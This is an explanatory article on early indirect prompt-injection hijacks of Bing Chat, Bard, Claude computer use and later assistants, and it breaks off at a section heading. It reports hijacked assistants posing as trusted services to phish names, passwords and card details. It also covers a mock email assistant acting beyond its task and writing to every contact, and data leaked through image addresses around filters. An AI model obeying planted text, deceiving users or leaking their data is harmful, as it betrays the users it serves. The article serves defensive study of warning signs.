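# Warning signs in the early prompt-injection hijacks of Bing Chat, Bard and Claude computer use

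## What indirect prompt injection is and how to look for its warning signs

Indirect prompt injection is a way of taking over an AI assistant through the material it reads. An attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document. An assistant working for someone else opens that material and follows the instructions as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried the attack on Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just built into its search engine and Edge browser. By October 2024, researchers had also demonstrated it on Google's chatbot Bard and on Anthropic's computer-use agent, a version of Claude that operated a computer through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line.

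The planted instructions are the *injected text*, and a session in which the assistant acts on them against its user's interest is a *hijack*. Anyone reviewing a hijack wants to know what warning signs there were, who could have noticed them, and whether they appeared early enough to matter.

### One stream of text

An assistant of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text and produces a continuation. The sequence usually opens with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far, the latest request, and whatever the assistant has fetched to answer it, such as search results or the page open in the browser. The surrounding software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text), with no separate channel for commands. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading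 the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the model process every part of the sequence.

Developers tag the text a model reads to mark where the user's words begin and where a fetched page begins. The tags also carry a ranking. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use a fetched page to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in it. However, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which speaker a model attributes each stretch of text to. If a command on a web page sounds like a user's request, the model internally represents it as one, whatever its tag. A model may still refuse an attack because it resembles one from training. Ye and colleagues think current defences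 rely mostly on this recognition, which is unreliable when the attack is new.

Conventional software is designed to keep code and data apart. Programmers can therefore reliably prevent *SQL injection*, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by sending the data separately from the command. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting an equally reliable fix for prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels, delimiters and written warnings as worth having but not a hard boundary.

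*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless classroom test of indirect prompt injection in current assistants. Howard gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. Their algebra was correct, but part of the assignment had come from hidden text in the document instead of from the user.

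### When the user is the attacker

People also attack assistants directly, by typing to them. In February 2023, a user named Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal the instructions Microsoft had written for it, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine, according to the news report *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*. In such cases, *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) explains, the command really does come from an authenticated user but conflicts with higher-ranking rules. Jailbreaking, in which a user presses for help that the assistant should refuse in any context, is also a direct attack.

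*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in an indirect attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on that task, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source and does not need to interact with the agent.

This changes who might report an attack. A direct attacker sees everything on the screen but has every reason to keep quiet, so the company running the service has to detect the attack. In an indirect attack, the victim is at the screen and can sometimes notice that something is wrong. But the victim usually has not seen the injected text and has no particular reason to be suspicious, because the assistant opened the page during an ordinary task.

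### What counts as a warning sign

A *warning sign* is anything observable that is more likely in a hijacked session than in an ordinary one. In symbols, S is a warning sign of a hijack H if P(S | H) > P(S | not H), and the ratio of the two probabilities measures its strength. Take some invented figures. A sign that turns up in 90% of hijacks and 60% of ordinary sessions has a ratio of 1.5, so seeing it should barely change anyone's mind. One that turns up in 30% of hijacks and 0.1% of ordinary sessions has a ratio of 300, even though it misses most hijacks. (How many alerts turn out to be true depends as well on how rare hijacks are.)

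The definition is about hijacks, and injected text is only an attempt at one. Gupta and Tembey built 2,000 attacks for each of two openly available models, Qwen and Gemma, and replaced some of the failures with strengthened versions that worked. Even so, only 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Injected text on a page is therefore strong evidence of an attempted hijack but much weaker evidence that the assistant obeyed.

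A detector can be better at spotting failed prompt injections than successful ones. PIShield, one of five detectors that Gupta and Tembey adapted and compared, learns to tell clean prompts from injected ones. On Qwen, it scored 0.90 at separating failed attacks from harmless prompts but only 0.64 at separating successful attacks from them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector like this can have a good average score and still do worst on successful attacks, which matter most.

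PIShield reads the model's internal activity, which requires running the model oneself. The researchers who attacked Bing Chat in 2023 had no such access, so a review of the early cases can use only evidence visible from outside the model.

### Five places to look

From the outside there are five *observation points*, roughly in the order in which a hijack reaches them.

The first place to look for warning signs is the content the model reads. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52. The software that converted the page to text for the model ignored the visual styling, so four of the instructions arrived as ordinary page text, including one to say that the service was free. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page would have exposed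 the difference, but hardly anyone does that before asking an assistant about a page.

*The assistant's words* are the part the user sees. In Howard's quiz, for example, the answer sheet has one more solution than the page has questions.

Warning signs in *the display and its web requests* are easier to miss. When a chat window shows a picture, the browser fetches it from whatever address the answer contains, without a click. If someone asks for a summary of a letter from the dentist and the browser contacts a site unrelated to the dentist or the chatbot's maker, that request is a warning sign. The picture may be tiny or blank, and the request appears in the browser's network log, which most people never open.

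An assistant with tools also leaves a trail of steps, called *the agent's actions*. A *task deviation* is an action that does not serve the user's request, such as downloading a program when the user asked for the library's opening hours.

The last place to look for warning signs is *the machine and network*. A laptop may be running a program that nobody meant to install, or have an open connection to an unfamiliar server. Security teams watched for these signs long before chatbots existed, and they can do so without knowing that an AI system was involved.

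### Going through a case

The same procedure serves for every case:

1. Put the events in order, from the planting of the text to the harm.
2. List what was observable at each step, at any of the five observation points.
3. For each sign, ask who could see it. The user, the company running the assistant and an employer's security staff have quite different views of one session.
4. Ask whether the sign came before the harm. That means fixing the moment of harm, for instance the instant at which private data leaves the browser. A sign that arrives later can still help with the clean-up.
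5. Ask how often the same sign appears in ordinary use.

In the quiz example, someone hands over the file, software extracts the text, and the assistant works through six problems and returns an answer sheet. The extracted text and the finished sheet were both observable. A teacher looking at the printed page could not have seen the extra problem, but could have counted the answers on the sheet. If the unrequested work is the harm, albeit a mild one, the extracted text could have served as a warning sign because it existed before the assistant began that work. The sheet appeared too late to be one.

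The fifth question asks how a sign behaves on a normal day, and it casts doubt on more signs than the other questions do, including many that look convincing. Assistants volunteer extras often enough that one more worked problem would alarm few teachers. An instruction inside a document doesn't prove much either, because to-do notes, formatting hints and leftover system messages all read like instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) argues that real failures often come from harmless leftovers of this sort, with no attacker involved.

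### Reading the write-ups

The people who carried out the early attacks also wrote the accounts of them, and that creates two traps.

One is hindsight, because a reader knows from the title that the page was malicious and the attack worked, so every odd detail seems to be a sign of it. The accounts also focus on the run that succeeded. *Hacking Google Bard*, on security researcher Johann Rehberger's weblog Embrace The Red, mentions only in a postscript that he needed ten tries to work out the attack. In the computer-use case, Claude did not go along with the first attempts to get the file onto the machine, according to *ZombAIs*, on the same weblog. A partial remedy is to describe each step as a bystander would have at the time. "The agent is downloading malware" becomes "the agent is downloading a file", and the question is then how often an agent downloads a file in ordinary use.

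The other trap is the *demonstration artefact*, a visible sign that a researcher added to prove success and that a real attacker would leave out. The clearest example is in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, where the hijacked chatbot printed a notice that the injection had succeeded and later another that data was being sent out. The Bard attack also printed a success message, and Greshake and colleagues had one of their own test assistants answer in a pirate accent. A reviewer should exclude these artefacts before counting signs, or the hijacks will look far easier to spot than they were.

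Timing can mislead in the same way. The Bing Chat leak came two conversation turns after the takeover because Rehberger wanted to show how much control an attacker had. The attack didn't require that delay, so a victim could not rely on having two turns of warning.

It is harder to decide whether clumsiness counts as a warning sign. Greshake and colleagues observed that a hijacked assistant might blatantly press its user for information. Nobody added this clumsiness for effect, so it is a real sign. But the researchers also expected later models to be more persuasive, so it would not stay useful for long.

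### Staged cases, in order

All the early indirect cases were staged. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own computer, planted nothing where the public might retrieve it, and left measuring success rates to future work. Rehberger attacked his own sessions, using a server he had set up. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, therefore lists the Greshake demonstration and the Bard leak under "Exercise" and reserves "Incident" for events such as real thefts.

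The cases prove that the attacks were possible, but they can't show how often anyone tried them on a real victim or how often an attempt would have worked. Evidence on real use came later. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into cryptocurrency payments, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) studied how prevalent such text is. The underlying weakness persisted after the 2023 products. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

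Dates need some care. MITRE ATLAS puts the Bard case on 23 November 2023, but the programmer Simon Willison had already linked to Rehberger's account on 4 November, as the weblog entry by Willison (2023) shows. From the original accounts and Willison's entries, the order is:

- **February 2023:** Kevin Liu, attacking directly as a user, gets Bing Chat to reveal its own instructions.
- **By 1 March 2023:** Greshake and colleagues show a web page that turns Bing Chat into a swindler asking for personal details; Willison (2023) links to the demonstration that day.
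- **8 April 2023:** Rehberger reports to Microsoft that Bing Chat can leak private data through an image address; Microsoft tells him on 15 June that it has fixed the fault.
- **19 September 2023:** Rehberger reports a similar leak in Bard, set off by a shared document; Google confirms a fix on 19 October.
- **By 25 October 2024:** Rehberger shows Claude's computer-use agent downloading and running malware from a web page, a demonstration that Willison (2024) links to on that date.

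## Bing Chat in 2023: page text that turned the assistant into a scammer

The paper that introduced indirect prompt injection began as a February 2023 preprint that included no tests on Bing Chat. In that version, *More than you've asked for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues mainly attacked a chat program they had built around one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with fake search results, web pages and emails. They also used injected text to change the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. They had access to few real products, so they couldn't say how widely the attacks would work.

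Greshake and his colleagues got access to Bing Chat after releasing the preprint, as he explains in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. In *Compromising LLMs*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues said that all the attacks had then worked on Bing as predicted. That slightly overstates the results, because they tested the attacks on email and long-term memory only in mock applications.

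The GPT-3 model often failed to ask for the user's name when the injected text told it to, or got the name and never passed it on. Bing Chat, which ran on the newer GPT-4, asked for the name and passed it on.

### How page text got into the conversation

Microsoft had put Bing Chat in a sidebar of its Edge browser. If the user switched the feature on, the chatbot could read the open page, for example to summarise a long article. Greshake told Vice that Bing took in some of the current tab's content when a sidebar conversation began, and that Microsoft hadn't made clear how it chose what to include. Text from the page was then already in the model's input, so it could affect the answer to any question, even one that wasn't about the page.

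The researchers wrote test pages containing instructions in text of zero size, which visitors can't see. They opened these pages from their own computer, so a page on the open web might not have had the same effect. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes a harmless test on the open web by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He added a line in white text to his online biography, asking Bing to mention cows. Bing later generated a biography of him stating that none of his awards were for his work with cows.

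An attacker doesn't have to own the page, either. A comment posted on someone else's site could carry the text, Greshake told Vice.

Greshake reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay from 21 March 2023, that the hijack also continued after the user moved to other websites and tabs, until they reset the chat on a clean page. Roman Semenov used this in a variation on the demonstration, in which Bing Chat had the user open their bank's website and then guided them through a transaction. Anyone reviewing such a session would need to check every page the user had open since the conversation began, because the page on screen when the harm happened may not contain the injected text.

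### A name, a gift card and a browser update

One demonstration was designed to obtain the user's real name. The user opened the prepared page, then the sidebar, and started an ordinary conversation. Bing Chat replied in a friendly way and worked in a question about the user's name. Once it had the name, it offered a link with a label that suited the topic. The link's address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the name, so clicking it would send the name to the attacker. The Black Hat talk illustrates this with a link about the landmarks of Paris that has "John Doe" in its address. According to Greshake's essay, the server could then forward the browser to the website the user expected, so nothing would look wrong even after the click.

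Even a name can be useful to an attacker. The researchers had in mind a government that plants text where journalists or whistleblowers are likely to find it, to learn who they are.

In the gift-card test, Bing Chat told the user that they had won an Amazon voucher and could collect it by following a link and logging in with their Amazon account. This is phishing, which collects passwords through a fake login page, but here the message came from the user's own search assistant rather than a stranger's email.

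In a third test, which concerned malware, Bing Chat pressed the user to follow a link on the pretext that the browser needed an update. Journalists described other versions that tried to get payment card details. In Vice's example, the chatbot said it was placing an order for the user and needed their card details. In MIT Technology Review's example, it posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products.

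The attacks took little skill. Greshake and colleagues report that their injected text often worked on the first try, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this. They gave no success rates, which would have depended on what the user asked and whether the persuasion held up over several replies. Bing Chat was also a closed product whose settings the researchers couldn't control. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a large public competition, later gave success rates on other systems for different strategies, including ordering the agent to act without telling the user.

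### How much the attacker had to write

One of the researchers' main observations was that an attacker might only need to outline a goal, because the model could work out how to reach it. The best evidence is the browser update, a pretext that Bing Chat generated itself. The paper's appendix prints two malware texts for Bing Chat, and neither mentions an update. One uses a different pretext, a Microsoft account that the user must confirm, and the other is just a request for a link that fits the conversation.

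Besides stating a goal, the other texts gave the model a false persona and told it to keep its instructions secret and put links behind innocent-looking labels. The gift-card text also named the prize. Bing Chat still wrote its own lines to suit whatever the user had asked, because none of the texts scripted the conversation.

Two victims of the same page could report quite different conversations, so someone investigating complaints who searches chat records for one fixed phrase might find only one of them. It would be better to search for the text on the page and the site behind the link.

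### The signs and who could see them

The table covers a session from when the page was opened to the click. "Microsoft" means the company's own systems, which handled both the page text and the conversation.

| Step | Sign | Who could see it | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page opens | Instructions in text that visitors can't see | Microsoft; the user only by inspecting the page's code | Some pages hide text for harmless reasons, but seldom orders to a chatbot |
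| The chat begins | A changed persona | The user, Microsoft | Bing Chat's tone was already erratic |
| The chat goes on | A personal question unrelated to the request | The user, Microsoft | Plausible for a name, very odd for a card number |
| The pitch | Urgency, such as a prize to claim or an update that can't wait | The user, Microsoft | Rare in search answers, common in advertising |
| The link appears | A label that hides where the link leads | The user, by checking the address; Microsoft | Most links have labels, but few lead somewhere other than the site they name |
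| After the click | A visit to an unfamiliar site | The user; an employer's security staff | Very common |

The first sign in the table appeared earliest, and the user had almost no chance of noticing it. It could also be tiny. In one test on a mock application, the injected text made up 1.8% of the model's input and was in the middle of a long encyclopedia article.

The changed persona was mostly a product of the demonstrations. In the version Vice described, Bing Chat greeted the user in a pirate accent and said the regular chatbot was offline because of technical difficulties, but the attack worked just as well without the accent. The gift-card text instructed the model to introduce itself as Bing Chat, so a victim would not have met an obviously new character.

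Even a real change of tone would have been weak evidence of an attack in February 2023, because Bing Chat was already known for unsettling replies. Microsoft had limited the length of conversations in response. Greshake and colleagues mention a case with no attacker. A user had written a critical post about the chatbot, and when someone asked Bing Chat to look that user up, it found the post and became hostile.

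A request for a password or card number is much stronger evidence of a hijack than a request for the user's name. Plenty of friendly chatbots ask what to call someone, but a search assistant seldom has a reason to want a password or card number. In Vice's example, Bing Chat's excuse was that it was placing an order, which the user could easily check by remembering whether they had asked to buy anything.

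People learn to distrust urgency and surprise prizes in email. These warning signs were less clear in Bing Chat because Microsoft was already exploring advertisements there, so users could have mistaken an unrequested offer from a shop for an ad.

The link is the strongest evidence. If its label names a news site but its address leads elsewhere, the user can see the mismatch before clicking, however well the model writes. But the user has to check the address, and has no reason to if the conversation is going smoothly. If the label describes a topic instead of naming a site, there is no clear mismatch to see.

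In a subtler variation, the injected text had Bing Chat add the attacker's link to an otherwise normal answer, after two real search results. The answer contained no personal question, urgency or new persona. The only warning sign was an unfamiliar address, and people use search engines to find unfamiliar addresses, so the user would have had almost no reason to suspect the link.

### A filter that did not cover the page

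Microsoft already had a defence against text of this kind. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but if the same text came from a web page, the session continued and the model followed the instructions.

Greshake could only infer from outside why this worked. Bing Chat seemed to have two layers of protection. Its standing instructions told the model to avoid unwanted behaviour and end the conversation if necessary, and a separate filter checked what the user typed and what the chatbot wrote. Text from web pages reached the model without passing through that filter. This design makes sense if the user is the only possible attacker, which Greshake argues developers had been assuming.

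Microsoft was in the best position to give an early warning because its systems received the injected text before Bing Chat responded, and the text resembled material that the company blocked when users typed it.

Extending the filter to web pages would probably have stopped these texts, but attackers would probably have soon found a way around it. The filter seemed to react to keywords and to well-known jailbreaks copied word for word. In another test, Greshake and colleagues put encoded instructions on the page, and Bing Chat decoded and obeyed them.

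Filtering can also block pages that aren't attacks. Greshake found that Bing Chat began to imitate the theft of the user's name after reading Vice's article about the attack. According to the essay, the article contains no injection, but it does quote part of the text from the pirate demonstration. A filter strict enough to block that text would also have blocked the news report.

### Microsoft's response

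The researchers informed Microsoft, OpenAI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In early March, Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action to help protect customers" and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". It also advised people to be careful about sharing sensitive personal information.

The reassurance about the preview version soon stopped applying. At first, only Edge Dev, a version for testers, had Bing Chat in its sidebar. On 14 March, BGR's *Microsoft Edge brings Bing AI chat to its new sidebar* (2023) reported that Microsoft was bringing it to ordinary Edge, and Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* confirm the move. People still needed access to the Bing preview, which had a waiting list. According to the same notes, Microsoft also raised the limit on a conversation from 10 turns to 15. The limit in its earlier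 notes was six. The increases gave a hijacked chatbot more time to win someone over.

Page text could still take control of Bing Chat three weeks after the wider release, whatever Microsoft had changed by then. In a test that Greshake and colleagues date to 4 April 2023, injected text made Bing Chat corrupt its own search queries, so it looked up the wrong things.

By 21 March, Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on github.io, the domain that hosted the researchers' demonstration. Greshake didn't know why Microsoft chose this measure. The demonstration still worked for anyone who downloaded the page and opened the copy in a test version of Edge. The block therefore left the weakness in place, and it also kept Bing Chat from reading the many unrelated projects on that domain.

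In April, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet". He did not comment on whether his team had found any evidence of indirect prompt injection before Bing Chat's launch, so it is unclear whether Microsoft missed the warning or saw it and launched anyway.

### Why the user still had to act

Bing Chat could search and write, but in these three demonstrations it could not complete the attack without the user. The attacker received the user's name only when the user clicked, and the Amazon password only when the user typed it into the fake page. The browser update did no harm until the user followed the link. In each case the assistant's message came before the harm, so the user had a chance to refuse.

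This also meant that people could stop a prompt injection without recognising it. Someone who never logs in through a link from a chat would have kept their password even without knowing that the page was malicious. A browser that blocks known scam sites could also have protected the password. Both defences work on the last step of the attack, which was the same as in many older scams. They were soon not enough even for Bing Chat, because Rehberger found a way to send data out in an image address, without a click.

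The evidence is weakest for the final step. Greshake and colleagues played the victim themselves and left the question of whether real users would fall for the scam to later studies.

A later experiment gives part of the answer. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three openly available models with four sets of standing instructions. One set was harmless. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal information by different methods:

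- asking for it directly in every exchange;
- helping with the user's request first and asking afterwards;
- adding sympathy, relatable stories and promises of confidentiality to that help.

The malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the harmless ones. Sympathy worked best, although Zhan and colleagues had expected the second method to collect the most. In many respects, participants saw little more privacy risk in the sympathetic chatbots than in the harmless ones. Larger models seemed to extract more information without making people much warier.

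The experiment differed from the Bing Chat attack in that its operator had instructed the chatbots to be malicious from the first message, whereas Bing Chat was a known product that became malicious because of text on a web page. The experiment also didn't require anyone to click a link. Even so, it suggests that a personal question is a poor warning sign when a chatbot asks it kindly, and that Microsoft's advice to be careful would have helped least against the most skilful version of the scam.

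### Mock assistants with memory and email

The mock applications showed what might happen when an assistant could use tools as well as talk. For the later version of the paper, the researchers ran them on GPT-4. The tools were imitations whose results the researchers supplied by hand, so the tests show how the model responded but not how a finished product would have behaved.

One assistant could save notes between conversations, and injected text led it to store an instruction in them. When the researchers reset the assistant and asked it to recall the last conversation, the stored instruction compromised it again. The visible result was a pirate accent, another artefact of the demonstration. A real attack would have left an entry in the notes that the user had never asked for, but most people would have no reason to look there. Microsoft has since found 31 companies trying something similar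 through "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. They used more than 50 different prompts, written to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

Another assistant handled email, and its standing instructions included a warning to avoid prompt injections. The user asked it to check for new messages, one of which contained instructions to send the same message to everyone in the address book. The assistant looked up the contacts and wrote to all three. Looking up contacts already went beyond the task, because the user had only asked about new mail, but the assistant showed the user nothing while it worked. It told the user that it had followed the email's instructions only after the messages had gone.

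## Bing Chat and Bard in 2023: private data sent out in image addresses

The Bing Chat scams worked only if the victim clicked a link or typed in a password. In April 2023, Johann Rehberger reported a way to get data out of the chatbot that required neither. Bing Chat put an image in its reply, and the user's browser sent out the data when it fetched the image.

### How an image can carry data out

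Chatbots usually format their replies in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to produce headings, bold type or images. To show an image, the model writes a short piece of text containing the image's web address. The chat window converts this text into web page code, and the browser fetches the image automatically, as on any web page.

Web addresses often include text after the site's name, such as a search term or the size of a picture, and the site receives that text as part of the request. In an *image-address leak*, injected text gets the model to write part of a conversation into the address of an image on an attacker's site, and the browser sends those words to the attacker when it tries to load the image. This works even if there is no image at the address, because the data goes out with the request.

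The harm therefore occurs when the browser sends the request. This is usually a split second after it receives the address, so a warning sign has very little time to be useful.

### Bing Chat: an early takeover and a later leak

For the demonstration, Rehberger prepared a web page with injected text and, further down, a secret. In the injected text, he instructed Bing Chat to wait two conversation turns and then write an image address containing a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. Rehberger's server received the summary and the secret.

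Embrace The Red points out that an attacker could have used just a comment or advertisement to steal any other data on the same page. The risk was presumably greatest on pages that show private information to logged-in users.

Rehberger's two-turn delay put cause and effect in different parts of the log. An investigator who started from the outgoing request and read the exchange around it would find only an ordinary question from the user and a reply with an unexplained image. The cause of the image is in the page text, which Bing Chat had read before its first reply.

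The address was also hard to read because Bing Chat had encoded the summary in a standard format that makes text look like a random string of letters and digits. The user would not have recognised their own words in it, although an investigator could decode it in seconds.

### Microsoft's list of permitted sites

Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June 2023, 68 days after his report, that it had put in a fix. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a later post on the same blog, Embrace The Red, dates the fix to May 2023. Microsoft may have made the change in May and told him in June.

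Rehberger could see only one part of the fix, a *content security policy*. This is a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material, and the website sends it to the browser with the page. Before fetching an image, the browser checks whether the site in the image's address is on the list. If it isn't, the browser doesn't send the request, so no data leaves. Bing Chat's new policy allowed images from four hosts, all belonging to Bing. It couldn't ban images altogether, because Bing Chat also created pictures on request.

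The browser enforces a policy like this, so it will refuse to contact a site that isn't on the list, however the attacker words the injected text. The website's operator can also set the policy so that browsers report refused requests. Such a report is about the best warning sign a reviewer can get, because it records an attempted leak that failed.

The policy doesn't prevent the hijack. Bing Chat could still follow the instructions in the page and write the address, or offer the user a link to click, as in the scams of a few weeks earlier. The browser checks only where a request is going, so data can still leave in a request to any site on the list.

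After the fix, Rehberger's earlier tests no longer worked. He attributed this partly to the policy but didn't know what else Microsoft had changed. Bing Chat also seemed to have put his test site on some kind of blocklist, so it was impossible to tell from a failed test there alone whether the policy or the blocklist had stopped the leak.

### Bard: a shared document and a trusted domain

Later in 2023, Google gave Bard *extensions*, which let it search YouTube, look up flights and hotels, and read the user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. This made it easier to reach a particular victim, because an attacker could email them the injected text or share a document containing it without their consent. In the Bing Chat case, the victim had to open a page containing the text.

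Rehberger first tested whether Bard would follow instructions in some of his old YouTube videos and in a Google document. It did, and the researchers Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake then helped him develop a way to leak data.

In the demonstration, a user chats with Bard and then brings a shared document into the conversation. The document is made to look like a notice from a legal department and contains instructions for Bard to write an image address that includes the first 20 words of the conversation. Bard does so in its next reply. The user had typed those words before Bard read the document, so the attack could expose text from before the hijack. Rehberger took only chat text, although by then Bard could also read people's email and files.

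Unlike Bing Chat, Bard already had a content security policy, which blocked Rehberger's first attempt to load an image from an outside server. But the policy allowed whole Google domains, including one that hosted scripts written by outsiders. The browser therefore sent the private data to a permitted Google address, where Rehberger collected it.

He reported this to Google in September 2023 and asked about progress a month later because he wanted to show the attack at Ekoparty, a security conference. Google then confirmed a fix. Embrace The Red reports that the policy had not changed and that Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger inferred that Google was now filtering out data that Bard tried to put into an address. When Willison linked to the account in November, he wanted to know how the fix worked and how well it would withstand variations of the attack. Anyone with a browser could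 have inspected the policy, but outsiders can only judge a filter on Google's own systems by trying to get past it.

### Comparing the signs

The same signs appear in both cases, with some differences that matter to a reviewer.

| Sign | Bing Chat | Bard | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image that nobody asked for | Two turns after the takeover | In the first reply after Bard read the document | Unusual, unless the question calls for pictures |
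| Conversation text in the image's address | An encoded summary | The user's exact words | Long addresses are common, but a user's own words are rare in an image address |
| The destination | An unfamiliar site | A Google domain | Browsers contact unfamiliar sites all day, and Google's even more often |

The most reliable sign is conversation text in an image's address, where there is no obvious reason for it to appear. Software could have found Bard's leak by comparing the address with the chat word for word. The same comparison would have missed Bing Chat's leak because the address contained an encoded summary, which might not share any long phrase with the chat even after decoding.

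Bing Chat's summary would still have stood out for other reasons. It included an image that the user hadn't requested, and the image's address sent a long, unreadable string to a site unrelated to Microsoft or the user's question. Each of these signs is weak evidence alone, but very few ordinary replies have all of them.

An employer's security staff would have seen much less. Web connections are normally encrypted, so a network monitor can record the name of the site but not the rest of the address, which held the data. In the Bing Chat case, the monitor would have recorded one more visit to an unknown site. In the Bard case, it would have recorded a visit to Google by someone using a Google product, which would not have looked suspicious.

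The best place to catch either leak was the software that displayed the reply, which had the complete address before the browser requested the image. The companies' servers had it even earlier, because they produced the reply. The software or the servers could have checked whether the user had asked for an image, whether the site was known, and whether the address contained suspicious text.

By the time the user saw the image, or the gap where it had failed to load, the browser had already requested it, so even an alert user could not have stopped the leak by watching the screen. Noticing the image could still help, for example by prompting the user to change a password that had been on the page.

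The success messages appeared only because this was a demonstration, but Bard's reply also lacked a proper answer to the user's question, because the document told Bard to print only the text it dictated. A user might notice the missing answer, but the leak didn't depend on leaving it out.

### Checks that ran too late

Having the address in time is only useful if the check comes before the browser's request. In two cases from 2026, it came after.

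One concerned Notion AI, the assistant in a popular app for notes and shared documents. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a job applicant's CV. When someone used Notion AI to update a hiring tracker from the CV, the assistant also added an image whose address contained the tracker's contents. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but according to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), the browser had requested the image before the user could answer, so refusing did not stop the data from being sent. The disclosure timeline in PromptArmor (2026) starts on 24 December 2025, and the report was marked "non-applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, and Notion got in touch the same day.

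The other case, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email, calendars and files. Unlike the 2023 leaks, it began when the victim clicked once on a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained instructions that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Some email titles contain security codes for logging in.

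Microsoft had a safeguard that turned risky code in Copilot's replies into harmless text, but it ran only after a reply was complete. Replies appear on the screen as Copilot writes them, and the browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared. Varonis notes that the finished reply might have looked odd to the victim, but by then the data had been sent. Varonis recommends cleaning up output as it is displayed.

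Both companies had recognised that outside images were risky. A reviewer who finds a warning or filter in a product's documentation should therefore still check when it runs. The log may record that the safeguard worked even though the data got out in the same session.

### The same flaw in other products

The 2023 fixes applied to particular products, and others continued to leak data. In a June 2024 entry about the same flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, Willison (2024) listed ChatGPT, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google's NotebookLM and Bard as other affected products. In 2026, Rehberger counted dozens of cases since 2023.

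NotebookLM is a Google tool for asking questions about uploaded files. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* describes a test using a customer list in which one customer has written injected text into her own profile. When the user asks to see that customer's record, NotebookLM displays an image whose address contains another customer's email address and a code. In a second test, the injected text took sales figures from a different file. The attacker needed to control only one field in a table, and many organisations let customers fill in such fields themselves.

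The leak in this demonstration was also delayed. NotebookLM printed its success message when the user asked for the whole list, but it leaked the data only when the user asked about that one customer. Without the message, which was another artefact, the first reply might have looked normal.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but still had not fixed it when he made it public, 132 days after reporting it. A fix was in place by 19 April 2024, within days of publication. Google responded much faster when Rehberger reported the same kind of leak in another of its products. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, the company took 22 minutes to confirm that the leak was a security problem and would be fixed.

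Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* describes a similar attack in August 2024 on AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. A manager asked AI Studio to analyse a set of performance reviews, one of which contained injected text. The injected text made AI Studio summarise each employee's review and put each summary into a separate image address. The images were transparent and one pixel in size, so the user could not see them. The browser's network log would have shown a burst of requests to one unfamiliar site, one for each review, a clearer sign than the single request in the earlier cases.

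AI Studio had no content security policy ten months after Google dealt with the Bard report. Google gave Rehberger no date for a fix through its official channel, so he contacted a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, on social media. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was showing image code as plain text instead of loading the image.

OpenAI took longer, adding its first safeguard in December 2023 after Rehberger had reported the leak in ChatGPT early that year. He found ways around the safeguard and found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. OpenAI has since described a stricter version, which treats an address as safe if the user typed it or if OpenAI's web crawler has already come across it. An address that the model has just made up fails this test. The test works well against this kind of leak because putting private data into an address almost always creates a new one. Rehberger considers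 it a significant improvement, though he expects that small amounts of information can still get out and that some developers will forget to use it.

### What testers saw of Gemini's filter

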